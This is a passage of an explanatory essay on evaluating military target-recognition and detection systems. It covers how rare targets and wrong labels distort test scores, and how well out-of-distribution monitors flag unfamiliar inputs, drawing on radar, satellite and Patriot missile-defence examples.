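Old test results may also no longer count after retraining. *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, a Federation of American Scientists paper on missile defence software, argues that proving a defence in one context does not prove it will work when adapted to another. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot system intercepted six targets on the test range. In the war it missed at least 28 of 29 missiles, according to outside analysts, though the US Army disputed their count. Iraq's Scud missiles had broken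 up as they fell and corkscrewed instead of following a smooth path. Iraq hadn't planned this, so an enemy can invalidate a test without intending to.

A later version of Patriot stopped nine out of nine missiles in the 2003 Iraq war, according to the Army, but it also shot down a British jet and an American jet. Its record against missiles did not show how it would behave with many friendly aircraft nearby.

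The argument applies well to recognition models, because retraining can damage abilities the model already had. In Shaya's radar experiments, adding new images of 30 vehicle types made the network worse at recognising the other ten. A model retrained on striped trucks therefore needs testing on both plain and striped trucks, especially since the enemy may go back to plain paint.

The essay's claim that only combat can prove a defence is too strong for this purpose. It concerns defence against nuclear missiles, where one miss can destroy a city and there is no time to update the software. A drone unit can survive a week of missed trucks. Rerunning a recognition test on stored images takes little effort, but it is harder to get pictures of the new disguise while the enemy is still using it.

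## What does a score mean when targets are rare and labels are uncertain?

A test set can match the field in terrain, sensor and the enemy's latest paint and still give a misleading score. Targets may be far more common in it than in the field, because testers need many of them to measure recall. Some of its labels may also be wrong, which leads testers to count some correct outputs as mistakes and some mistakes as correct.

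### One target in a thousand

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, which means that it raises an alert for 1 in every 100 objects that are not targets. These are its results on 100,000 objects:

| Share of objects that are targets | Targets found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
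| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The detector is the same in every row, so precision changes only because of prevalence shift. A tester whose test set is half targets and half other objects would report a precision of 98.9 percent, but a user who meets one target per thousand objects would find that 11 of every 12 alerts are false.

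If π is the share of objects that are targets, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = π · r / [π · r + (1 − π) · f]

The calculation is easier with odds. An alert multiplies the odds that an object is a target by r/f, which is 90 here. Even odds become 90 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

When targets are rare, better recall barely improves precision. At one target per thousand objects, raising recall from 90 to 100 percent lifts precision from 8.3 to 9.1 percent, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1 to 0.1 percent lifts it to 47 percent. Testers therefore need a precise estimate of the false-positive rate, which requires many images without targets. If a detector raises no false alarms on n such images, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes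 about 30,000 independent images with no false alarms.

Much of the public research on radar recognition doesn't measure false alarms. According to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), the original MSTAR data include a decoy object, but the vast majority of studies leave it out. Every test image in those studies shows a type of vehicle the network was trained to recognize, so a score of 99 percent doesn't show how often the network would classify a farm tractor as a tank.

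### Sixteen missile sites in southeast China

Researchers at the University of Missouri have measured how rarity affects the detection of a real military target. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, trained a network on satellite images of fewer than 100 sites and reached an average accuracy of 98.2 percent. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, tried a newer network. In cross-validation, where each image is used in turn as test data, it recognised 99.0 percent of the sites and correctly rejected 99.75 percent of the images without one.

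The test used 101 images of sites and 404 of ground five kilometres away from them, so 99.75 percent means one false alarm in 404 images. With a count that small, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 70.

The team then ran the network over about 90,000 square kilometres of southeast China, an area with 16 known sites that it had not been trained on. The search divided the land into 19.7 million overlapping windows. Only 2,079 windows passed the confidence threshold, whereas a false-positive rate of 0.25 percent would have produced about 49,000 false alarms. Software merged neighbouring windows into 354 candidate locations, which included all 16 sites and 338 false alarms. Precision was therefore 4.5 percent, compared with about 99 percent in cross-validation.

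Cross-validation greatly overstated precision, but the forecast of 49,000 false alarms was far too high. The search counted only windows where the network's confidence was at least 0.9, which removes many false alarms. The 404 test images may also have been harder than average, since ground near a missile site probably looks more like a missile site than most farms and forests do.

A precision of 4.5 percent is less of a problem if a person checks the candidates. In the group's earlier study, reviewers checked about 2,100 candidates in 42 minutes on average, a little over a second each, and finished 81 times faster than people who searched the images by eye. At that pace, 354 candidates would take about seven minutes. The same precision would be disastrous in a drone that attacked everything it flagged.

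Cannaday and colleagues cut the false alarms further by running separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles at each candidate location. One combination kept all 16 sites with 39 false alarms, and another kept 15 sites with 11. These results probably overstate performance somewhat, because the team tried over 200 combinations and picked the best by their scores on the same 16 sites.

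Rarity makes recall hard to measure too. The detector found all 16 sites, but a detector with a true recall of 80 percent would do the same about 3 percent of the time. The other missile sites in China couldn't serve as extra test examples because the team had already used them for training.

### Counting false alarms by area or time

A false-positive rate needs a count of non-targets, and a detector that sweeps across a landscape has no natural one. The windows in the Chinese search overlapped by 75 percent. With an overlap of 50 percent, there would have been about a quarter as many windows over the same land, and the same 338 false locations would have made up a different share of them. Dividing by area avoids the problem. The search produced about 3.8 false alarms per 1,000 square kilometres, however the software cut up the images. (Cannaday and colleagues give 3.1, probably because they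 counted the overlap between image tiles twice.)

Planners also know the search area in advance. For a detector that examines half-metre satellite imagery in small overlapping windows, the team estimates that even 99 percent accuracy means 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, or almost nine per square kilometre. False alarms per hour are more useful for a sensor that watches one place, or for an operator who can check only a limited number of alerts in a shift.

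Recall means little without one of these figures beside it. *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* (2022) compares methods for finding changes, such as newly arrived vehicles, between radar images. With both set to detect 98 percent of the targets, the new method raised about one false alarm per three square kilometres and an older one raised about 25 per square kilometre, a difference that recall alone would not show.

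What counts as a low false alarm rate depends on the task. *A large comparison of feature-based approaches for buried target classification* (2017) compares radar-based detectors of buried objects at up to 0.02 false alarms per square metre, or one every 50 square metres. A team clearing a road might accept that rate, but it amounts to 20,000 false alarms per square kilometre. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) reports that for air defence radars, the probability of a false alarm is typically below one in a million per decision, yet a radar that makes a million decisions a second could raise a false alarm every second.

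Infrared researchers often count the pixels in false detections rather than the detections. Pang and colleagues warn that this can give too little weight to small false alarms and too much to large ones. In an image of 640 by 512 pixels, one glint of 60 pixels gives the same rate as 15 specks of four pixels each, about 183 false pixels per million. The specks make far more work for an operator, or for software that has to track each one. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) therefore recommends counting false detections per frame when tracking workload matters.

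Converting between these measures takes only a few facts about the mission. Suppose a drone searches 20 square kilometres an hour, and its detector examines two frames a second and averages 0.05 false alarms per frame:

- 7,200 frames × 0.05 = 360 false alarms per hour
- 360 ÷ 20 = 18 false alarms per square kilometre

If each rock or shed that the detector mislabels as a vehicle causes false alarms in 12 consecutive frames, the operator has 30 different false objects to check per hour, or 1.5 per square kilometre. With one vehicle per ten square kilometres and a recall of 90 percent, the drone finds 1.8 vehicles an hour along with those 30 false objects, so its precision is about 6 percent. The test report has to state whether it counted frames or objects, because the two counts differ by a factor of 12.

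None of these rates carries over automatically to new terrain. A detector that raises one false alarm per square kilometre over fields may raise fifty over a town, because a town has more things that look like trucks.

### A threshold chosen on balanced data

A tester who picks the confidence threshold with the highest accuracy on a balanced test set will usually pick one that is too lenient for the field. Here are two settings of an invented detector:

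| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| Targets found among 100,000 objects (100 are targets) | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms among the same objects | 999 | 10 |
| Time to check all alerts at 30 seconds each | 9 hours | 35 minutes |

The lenient setting scores more than 14 points higher on the balanced test. But an analyst with only an hour to review alerts would do much better with the strict setting, because an hour is enough to check only about a ninth of the lenient setting's alerts, and that ninth would contain around ten real targets. An army hunting for nuclear missiles might still prefer the lenient setting and hire more analysts. The choice depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms, which a balanced accuracy score leaves out.

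A model's confidence also means something different when targets are rare. Suppose a model is well calibrated on test data in which half the objects are targets, so that 90 percent of its alerts with a confidence of 0.9 are right, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one object in a thousand is a target in the field, the odds fall to 9 to 999, and fewer than 1 percent of alerts with that confidence are right. An alert then reaches an even chance of being right only at a confidence of 0.999. A developer can correct the confidence by multiplying its odds by the ratio of field to test prevalence odds, provided that only prevalence has changed and someone has a fair estimate of the field prevalence.

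Testers can measure recall on a large sample of targets and false alarms on a large sample of ordinary countryside, then calculate precision for several plausible levels of prevalence. The test set therefore doesn't need 999 empty scenes for every target.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied Patriot batteries defended against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's development began in the 1960s and the Army activated the first battalion in 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). Patriot followed rules written by engineers and was not a machine learning system, but the arithmetic of rare targets applies to any detector.

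A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force rounds this to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. With about 60 batteries in the field, it estimated that there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to deaths. With two million observations, a failure rate of one in a million would be enough for two mistaken engagements.

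Patriot batteries fired on two friendly aircraft after the system classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. Three crew members died. Patriot wrongly engaged 1 in 20,500 sorties, an error rate of 0.005 percent. But by this count it engaged only 11 objects, nine missiles and two aircraft, so 18 percent of the objects it engaged were friendly.

The rarity of targets was only one cause of the shootings. The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the batteries had weak links to other radars. The task force also criticised the largely automatic operating mode, which suited heavy missile attacks, and the training of crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. But a trial with nine missiles and nine friendly aircraft would almost certainly not have revealed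 the danger, because at a rate of 1 error in 20,500 flights, the chance of no errors in nine flights is 99.96 percent.

### Where wrong labels come from

All these calculations assume that the tester knows which objects are targets. In the Chinese search, the original list included only 14 of the 16 missile sites. The other two were identified during the group's earlier study. If the group had scored its network against the original list, those two correct detections would have counted as false alarms.

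Two experienced analysts can disagree about how to label a vehicle in a satellite photo. A tank can look just like a self-propelled howitzer if the photo is too coarse to show its gun barrel. A vehicle half under a tree may show only its engine deck. A burnt-out tank can look undamaged from above if its turret is still in place, and a good decoy gets the label of whatever it imitates. When the vehicle is behind enemy lines, nobody can inspect it to check the label.

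Radar images are harder to label because they don't look like what the eye would see. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* treats some wrong labels as unavoidable in real radar work, because labelling takes expert knowledge that is too scarce for large datasets, the targets don't identify themselves, and grainy noise and geometric distortion obscure their shapes.

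Careful labelling procedures reduce the problem but do not remove it. xView is a public dataset of satellite images covering 1,415 square kilometres, with about a million labelled objects in 60 classes. *xView* (2018) describes how annotators were trained, worked at a single facility, followed detailed guidelines and had their work checked several times. Even so, *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery* (2018) found the labels inconsistent enough to raise the measured number of false positives, and merged classes for that reason. Trucks with a box body, for example, were a class with 3,653 training examples and looked very much like trucks carrying liquid.

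xView's annotators also skipped any object that was less than about 20 percent visible. A rule like that is necessary, but it means that a detector which correctly finds a truck with one corner showing gets a false alarm for it.

### Maven's annotators

Project Maven first relied on volunteers from the military services to label its video. Manson told The Wire China that the volunteers weren't good enough or consistent, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with varying success. She says labelling is still a problem.

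Labelling is now also a large business. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, asked for bids on a labelling contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. NGA (2024) called it the agency's largest labelling effort so far, and its officials told Breaking Defense it was the largest US government project to label data for AI to date. Enabled Intelligence, a startup, won the contract in September 2025. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) gives the term as three years with an option for four more.

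The $708 million is the most the agency can spend, not an amount it has promised, and Maven is only one of the programmes that can draw on it. The contract also covers text. The agency put the full request for bids on a classified website, so outsiders can't see what error rate it allows. The money can pay for better training and for several people to label each image, but they still won't be able to see what is under a camouflage net.

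### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a model decides between "target" and "no target" and is truly right 95 percent of the time. Suppose 5 percent of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 percent

A perfect model would score 95 percent on this test because 5 percent of the labels are wrong. A tester who knows the label error rate e can recover true accuracy with the formula (measured accuracy − e) ÷ (1 − 2e), which corrects a score of 90.5 percent to 95 percent. Independent label errors also don't change the ranking of models. For example, two models with true accuracies of 99 and 95 percent would score 94.1 and 90.5 percent.

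Errors that the labels and the model share are more harmful, because they raise the score. If annotators always label a certain decoy as a launcher, a model trained on their labels learns to do the same, and the test counts its answer as correct. If 5 percent of the labels and 5 percent of the model's outputs are wrong, the measured accuracy is 90 percent plus twice the share of images on which both are wrong. When the errors coincide completely, a model that is right 95 percent of the time scores 100 percent. Such overlap is likely when the same people label both the training and test data under the same guidelines.

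There is good evidence that models do this with ordinary photographs. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a model's predictions, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. Error rates ranged from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to 10 percent for quick sketches, and averaged at least 3.3 percent. In ImageNet, a well-known set of photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong, or about 6 percent.

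Correcting those labels did not change the overall ranking of models. But on the mislabelled images, larger models predicted the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. If the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet rose by 6 percent, the small ResNet-18 would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Military labels could well be that much worse than ImageNet's, since identifying military targets takes more expertise than identifying everyday objects.

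Labels for military video have serious errors too. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020) examines a public set of videos for training systems that spot hostile drones. In 66 of 100 videos, human operators preferred corrected labels to the published ones. A perfect tracker could score at most 86.4 percent against the published labels of the separate test set. If that ceiling is right, any tracker that scores 90 percent must be reproducing some of the labels' mistakes. In the landmine experiment, swapped labels had likewise lowered the detectors' scores by about 25 points.

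When targets are rare, even a small rate of labelling errors can badly distort a detector's score. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, and annotators wrongly label 0.1 percent of the rest as targets. The labels then include about 100 false targets as well as the 100 real ones. A perfect detector finds only the real ones, so its measured recall is about 50 percent. Targets that annotators overlook inflate the measured false-alarm rate. If annotators miss one vehicle per ten square kilometres, a perfect detector appears to raise 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, and it could lower that figure only by missing real vehicles.

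### Three ways to get better labels

Having several people label each image greatly reduces errors from carelessness. If each annotator is wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong 0.7 percent of the time and a majority of five 0.1 percent. But the same budget then covers only a third or a fifth as many images. The annotators have to work without seeing each other's answers or the model's, or their mistakes won't be independent.

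Adding annotators helps much less with images that fool everyone. If 2 percent of the vehicles are decoys good enough to deceive any analyst, a hundred annotators will still get that 2 percent wrong. Northcutt and colleagues found that a correction on which all five workers agreed was not always right. Their shortcut of checking only flagged labels can cut the work by as much as 90 percent, but the algorithm flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It therefore tends to miss labeling mistakes that the model also makes, and these are the ones that inflate scores.

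An "uncertain" label lets annotators record that an image doesn't show enough to decide the answer. They could have used it often in ImageNet, where no answer had a majority for 598 of the 2,916 wrong labels. The Defense Science Board's task force did something similar with the nine Patriot engagements. It declared eight successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and called the ninth only a "probable success".

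Testers then have to decide how to score the uncertain images. Northcutt and colleagues left theirs out of the corrected accuracy. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it makes a test easier than the field, where blurred and half-hidden vehicles are common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images are uncertain and the model gets 855 of the other 900 right. Reporting 95 percent accuracy would be misleading, because accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 85.5 to 95.5 percent. A test report can give that range. Annotators can also use a broader label, such as "tracked vehicle", when they are sure of that much.

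Only independent confirmation can reveal a good decoy. This is easy on a test range, because the testers parked the vehicles and know what each one is. In war, someone has to reach the site or at least get a much sharper picture of it from another sensor. Even a visit is weaker evidence if it comes late, because wrecks may have been towed away by then, which was a point of dispute in Kosovo.

Testers can't visit every site, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose they check 400 images on the ground and find that the labels were wrong on 20, the model was wrong on 20, and both were wrong on 12. If the errors were independent, they would overlap on about one image. The model would score 96 percent against the labels when its true accuracy is 95 percent, and the testers would know that the model and the labels tend to be wrong on the same images.

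When targets are rare, a random sample of 400 patches of countryside may not contain a single tank. The sample should therefore include many alerts and labelled targets, and the testers should weight the results to account for this. The sites they can reach will mostly be in territory their own side holds. An enemy's best-hidden launchers will probably be missing from the sample, as they probably are from the labels.

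## Can a model tell that it is seeing something unfamiliar?

No test set will contain every vehicle an enemy owns or every kind of weather, so developers often add a monitor, software that flags inputs unlike the training data so that a person can check them or the system can refrain from acting on them. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*. In *open-set recognition*, the model classifies vehicles from the classes it was trained on and rejects objects that belong to none of them.

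### A known label for every object

The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits a₁, a₂ and so on into probabilities:

p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ exp(a_j)

These class probabilities always add up to 1. A network with only the classes "tank" and "truck" must therefore divide all of its probability between them, even for a picture of a cow.

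Confidence can also rise as an input moves away from the training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that earlier layers compute from the image. Suppose a tank gets logits of 2 and 0, which give a confidence of 88 percent. An object with the same features at twice the strength gets logits of about 4 and 0, and a confidence of 98 percent, even though no tank in the training data looked like that. High confidence is therefore no evidence that the object is familiar. The Air Force program, for example, stayed 90 percent confident while it was right about a quarter of the time.

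*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a common early method, which rejects an input if the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold. This assumes that unknown objects get low probabilities, but the survey argues that the range of possible unknowns is enormous and that models assign high confidence to some of them, including deliberately altered images. *OSAD* (2024), which covers aircraft detection in radar images, cites similar evidence from ordinary photographs, where most detectors were overconfident when they mistook unknown objects for known ones.

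### New vehicles and new conditions

If a missile launcher belongs to none of the model's classes, every label the model can give is wrong, and the only correct response is to reject the input. But the model may well label a known tank correctly the first time it sees one in snow, because the correct label is available. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists new target categories and unseen imaging conditions as separate problems that a recogniser must handle.

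A monitor can detect new conditions and still reject mostly correct answers. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a network on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another with the same classes. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent. A monitor that flagged every photograph in the second collection would have detected the shift perfectly, but the network classified about five in six of those photographs correctly.

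An input can also be unfamiliar to the model even when it is within the model's intended use. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned that sign. An enemy launcher seen from a new angle is like the rare sign. In Shaya's radar experiments, networks assigned most images of such vehicles to other known types.

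### What each method computes

All the methods below give each input a score and reject it if the score is too high.

The simplest uses the *maximum softmax probability*:

score = 1 − max p_k

Softmax confidence needs no change to the network, but it only compares the classes with one another. Logits of 12, 6 and 5 for one image give the same probabilities as logits of 6, 0 and −1 for another, with 99.7 percent for the first class in both cases. The first image matched that class much more strongly, but softmax discards this information.

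The *energy* score keeps it:

score = −log Σ exp(a_k)

The energy is about −12 for the first image and −6 for the second, so the second counts as less familiar. *OSAD* reports that earlier researchers found higher energy for unknown classes. A similar measure, the maximum logit, uses only the largest raw score.

*Distance in feature space* takes three steps. The developer runs the training images through the network and records their features z just before the last layer. Averaging these for each class gives a typical point μ_c. The score of a new image is its distance to the nearest of these points:

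score = min ‖z − μ_c‖

The Mahalanobis distance refines this by accounting for how much the training features vary in each direction. A difference of two units counts for much more in a direction where tanks hardly differ than in one where they often differ by five.

*OpenMax* uses distances to add an "unknown" class. For each known class, the developer fits a curve to the largest distances among its training images to estimate how far out a genuine member can lie. If a new image lies beyond that range, OpenMax moves most of the class's logit to "unknown" and then applies softmax. Suppose an image gets logits of 8 for "tank" and 1 for "truck". Softmax alone would give "tank" 99.9 percent. If the curve gives a 90 percent chance that the image is too far out to be a tank, OpenMax moves 7.2 of the 8 points to "unknown", and softmax then gives "unknown" 99.6 percent.

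*Ensembles* consist of several networks, perhaps five, trained from different random starting points. The score is the variance of their probabilities, which should be low for familiar images and higher for others. Running five networks takes five times the computing power of running one, which a small drone may not have. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Neither method protects against a shortcut that all the networks learned from the same data, because they will then give the same wrong answer.

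### Hidden ships and hidden tanks

Researchers usually compare these scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 percent. A result below 50 percent means unfamiliar inputs tend to look more familiar than the familiar ones.

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier's scores could pick out a type of ship left out of its training. They used two sets of satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats, and trained a small classifier on top of each of six pretrained networks. The table gives the AUROC of the best of the six.

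| Dataset and hidden type | Softmax | Dropout | Distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, cargo | 62.9% | 51.7% | 59.6% |
| FUSARShip, fishing | 42.1% | 49.0% | 66.3% |
| FUSARShip, tanker | 42.5% | 50.2% | 87.9% |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 45.8% | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75.0% | 52.0% | 82.9% |
| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58.4% | 51.5% | 48.0% |

In three of the six rows, even the best network tended to be more confident about the hidden ships than about the ones it was trained on. Distance did best in four rows, but it was no better than guessing for tankers in OpenSARShip. Dropout was close to guessing throughout, partly because the team could apply it only to the small classifier, not to the large network underneath. The figures also overstate the performance a developer could expect, since the developer has to choose a network before knowing which will do best.

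Accuracy on known ships was a poor predictor of how well unfamiliar ones were detected. With cargo ships hidden, the best FUSARShip classifier averaged 92.6 percent accuracy on the other two types, but the distance method scored only 59.6 percent. With tankers hidden, the classifier averaged 70.5 percent and the distance method scored 87.9 percent.

The two good results for distance came from the rarest ship type in each dataset, which had only about 140 to 150 images. (The paper's table seems to swap the image counts for tankers and fishing boats, because its accuracy figures add up only with the counts reversed.) Image detail may also have mattered. A 200-metre tanker is about 130 pixels long in FUSARShip but only ten in OpenSARShip, which leaves little to distinguish it from a cargo ship.

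Some older results on military targets use the MSTAR vehicles. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained networks on seven of the ten vehicles and hid the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72. A network was correct when it named a known vehicle or rejected a hidden one. The paper's own method, which trains the network to leave room for unknown classes, scored 89.0 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for maximum logit and 73.7 percent for OpenMax.

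Those figures look better than they are. Known vehicles made up 1,838 of the 2,425 test images, so a classifier that identified every known vehicle correctly and never rejected anything would have scored 75.8 percent, more than OpenMax did. MSTAR's backgrounds may also make unknown vehicles too easy to detect. A network could reject the T-72 because the grass around it did not appear in the training images.

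### Why no method catches every unknown

Unknown vehicles are hardest to reject when they resemble known ones. In the MSTAR experiment, the hidden vehicles overlapped with the 2S1 howitzer and the BTR-60 in the basic network's feature space. One of the hidden vehicles was the BTR-70, the BTR-60's similar-looking successor. Networks that Camus and colleagues trained on simulated images mistook a fifth of T-72s for T-62s, even though the training covered both tanks. A network trained on the T-62 but not the T-72 would have had even less basis for separating them.

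Test results depend heavily on which unknown objects the testers choose. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) split the MSTAR vehicles into two groups of five. When the network was trained on the 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70, the maximum softmax probability separated them fairly clearly from the other five. When they swapped the groups, the separation became much worse. The best threshold hardly changed, so retuning it would not have helped. Lee and Kim also warn that a threshold tuned on a few unknowns gets less accurate as new ones appear, and that nobody can keep recalibrating it on a battlefield.

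A better method can't remove this limit altogether. For any detector that accepts 95 percent of familiar images, it is mathematically possible for an unknown vehicle to produce only images that the detector also accepts. The detector would catch none of that vehicle's images, whereas flagging 5 percent of all images at random would catch about 5 percent of them. So no detector beats random flagging on every possible unknown.

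The unfamiliar objects a model meets in practice are a much smaller set than all possible ones, and a detector may do well on most of them. But an enemy has a reason to disguise its launchers as ordinary trucks, which makes the detector more likely to miss them. A claimed detection rate therefore means little without a list of the unfamiliar objects used to measure it.

### Comparing a batch of images

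One foggy image may be chance, but sixty in a row suggest that the weather has changed. A batch-level test compares a window of recent inputs with a reference set from the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one feature and finds the share of values below each level t in both sets, F_window(t) and F_reference(t). Its statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_window(t) − F_reference(t)|

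The test then calculates how often a gap that large would arise by chance if nothing had changed. A network has many features to test, so the developer needs a stricter threshold than for a single test. With 512 features and a 5 percent threshold, about 26 would appear to have changed even in ordinary data.

Almansour and Tonguz tried both approaches on their aerial photographs. They trained three networks on the RESISC45 dataset and used two other datasets, AID and UC Merced, as the shifted data. With the smallest network, ResNet-18, and UC Merced, six single-image methods reached an AUROC of only 71 to 77 percent, and the distance-based method did best. They also report a false-positive rate of 83 to 88 percent at a true-positive rate of 95 percent, but don't say which images count as positive. The methods would be of little use in either case, because they either passed at least 83 percent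 of the shifted images as familiar or flagged at least 83 percent of the familiar ones.

The batch tests were run on windows of 16, 32 or 64 shifted images. Detection generally improved with window size. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps instead of taking the largest, detected most shifts even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance did badly on small windows. Results also varied with the network and the dataset.

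Shift is easier to detect in a window of images than in a single image because averaging the scores reduces random variation. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 77 percent means that the familiar and shifted averages are about one standard deviation apart, so the scores of individual images overlap a lot. The average score of 16 independent images has a standard deviation a quarter as large, so the two groups are about four of these smaller standard deviations apart.

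However, the experiment measured detection only on shifted windows. A test that raised the alarm every time would have scored 100 percent, so the results don't show how often these methods would interrupt an operator needlessly. False alarms could be a serious problem with drone video, where 64 consecutive frames cover about two seconds and show the same field. Such a window differs from a varied reference set even when nothing about the field is new. Flying from a village to open farmland also changes the mix of objects, which can set off the alarm without making the model less accurate.

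Batch tests are also slower. At one image per second, a batch of 64 takes about a minute to collect, and the reported timings exclude this wait. Most of the single-image methods needed less than a millisecond per image, and the slowest needed about four. A batch test also can't identify which image is unusual, so it will probably miss one new launcher among 63 ordinary trucks. Batch tests are better suited to deciding whether to trust the model in a new theatre, while single-image scores are better suited to deciding whether to trust a particular label.

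### Does confidence stay calibrated?

A model cannot be calibrated on an unknown class, because every label it can assign is wrong and the right confidence is zero. On known vehicles in new conditions, it can stay calibrated if its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

Older networks often failed to tell when an input was unfamiliar. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network calibrated on familiar data, by dividing its logits by a suitable constant, could still be overconfident on blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs. Of the methods they tested, ensembles of networks generally stayed best calibrated on such images. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that newer image networks, especially those built on transformers rather than convolutions, were better calibrated and lost less of their calibration when the data shifted.

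That is real progress, but it comes mostly from everyday photographs and is weak evidence of how a radar recogniser would perform when moved from desert to jungle. The ship experiments don't settle the question either, because they measure AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked. Halving every confidence would ruin calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. Had ResNet-18's average confidence stayed at 98 percent on UC Merced, a set of ordinary aerial photographs, users would have expected 2 errors per 100 images and got 16. Checking whether confidence still matches accuracy requires labelled images from the new conditions, which an army usually lacks when it arrives.

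### What a rejection costs

Developers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs. Suppose such a monitor also catches 80 percent of unfamiliar ones, which is better than most of the results above. These are its flags for 10,000 objects:

| Share of objects that are unfamiliar | Unfamiliar objects flagged | Familiar objects flagged | Share of flags that are useful |
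|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

In the first row, an analyst who spends 30 seconds on each flag needs more than four hours to find eight unfamiliar objects. So few of the flags are useful because of the same base-rate effect that gives a detector of rare targets low precision. An operator who finds that 98 percent of the flags are needless will probably start to ignore them.

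In the OpenSARShip data, for example, fishing boats made up about 2 percent of the images. The best method for detecting them when they were left out of training measured each image's distance from the centre of all the training data. It had a high AUROC of 83.7 percent, but its precision, averaged over the possible thresholds, was only about 23 percent, so more than three-quarters of its flags would typically have been false alarms.

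Flagging a familiar image is less wasteful when the classifier has got it wrong, but most of the needless flags in the ship experiments didn't fall on such images. When Awais and colleagues tested the distance scores on known ships from the same dataset, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones at best slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 41 to 57 percent.

If no analyst is available, for example because jamming has cut a drone's radio link, the drone does nothing when the model rejects an object. It then leaves about 5 percent of familiar targets alone. That may be acceptable if it keeps the drone from attacking an ambulance of an unfamiliar type, but not for an air defence system that has one chance to stop a missile. If a familiar tank had an independent 5 percent chance of being flagged as unfamiliar in each video frame, it would have a 64 percent chance of being flagged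 at least once in 20 frames. The software should therefore require flags in several frames before it rejects an object.

AUROC doesn't show any of these drawbacks because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) uses a more practical measure, the share of known inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly at a threshold where it also accepts a stated share of unknown inputs. A buyer can use this measure to see how much useful work the system still does after the monitor rejects some inputs.

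### A monitor built from the same data

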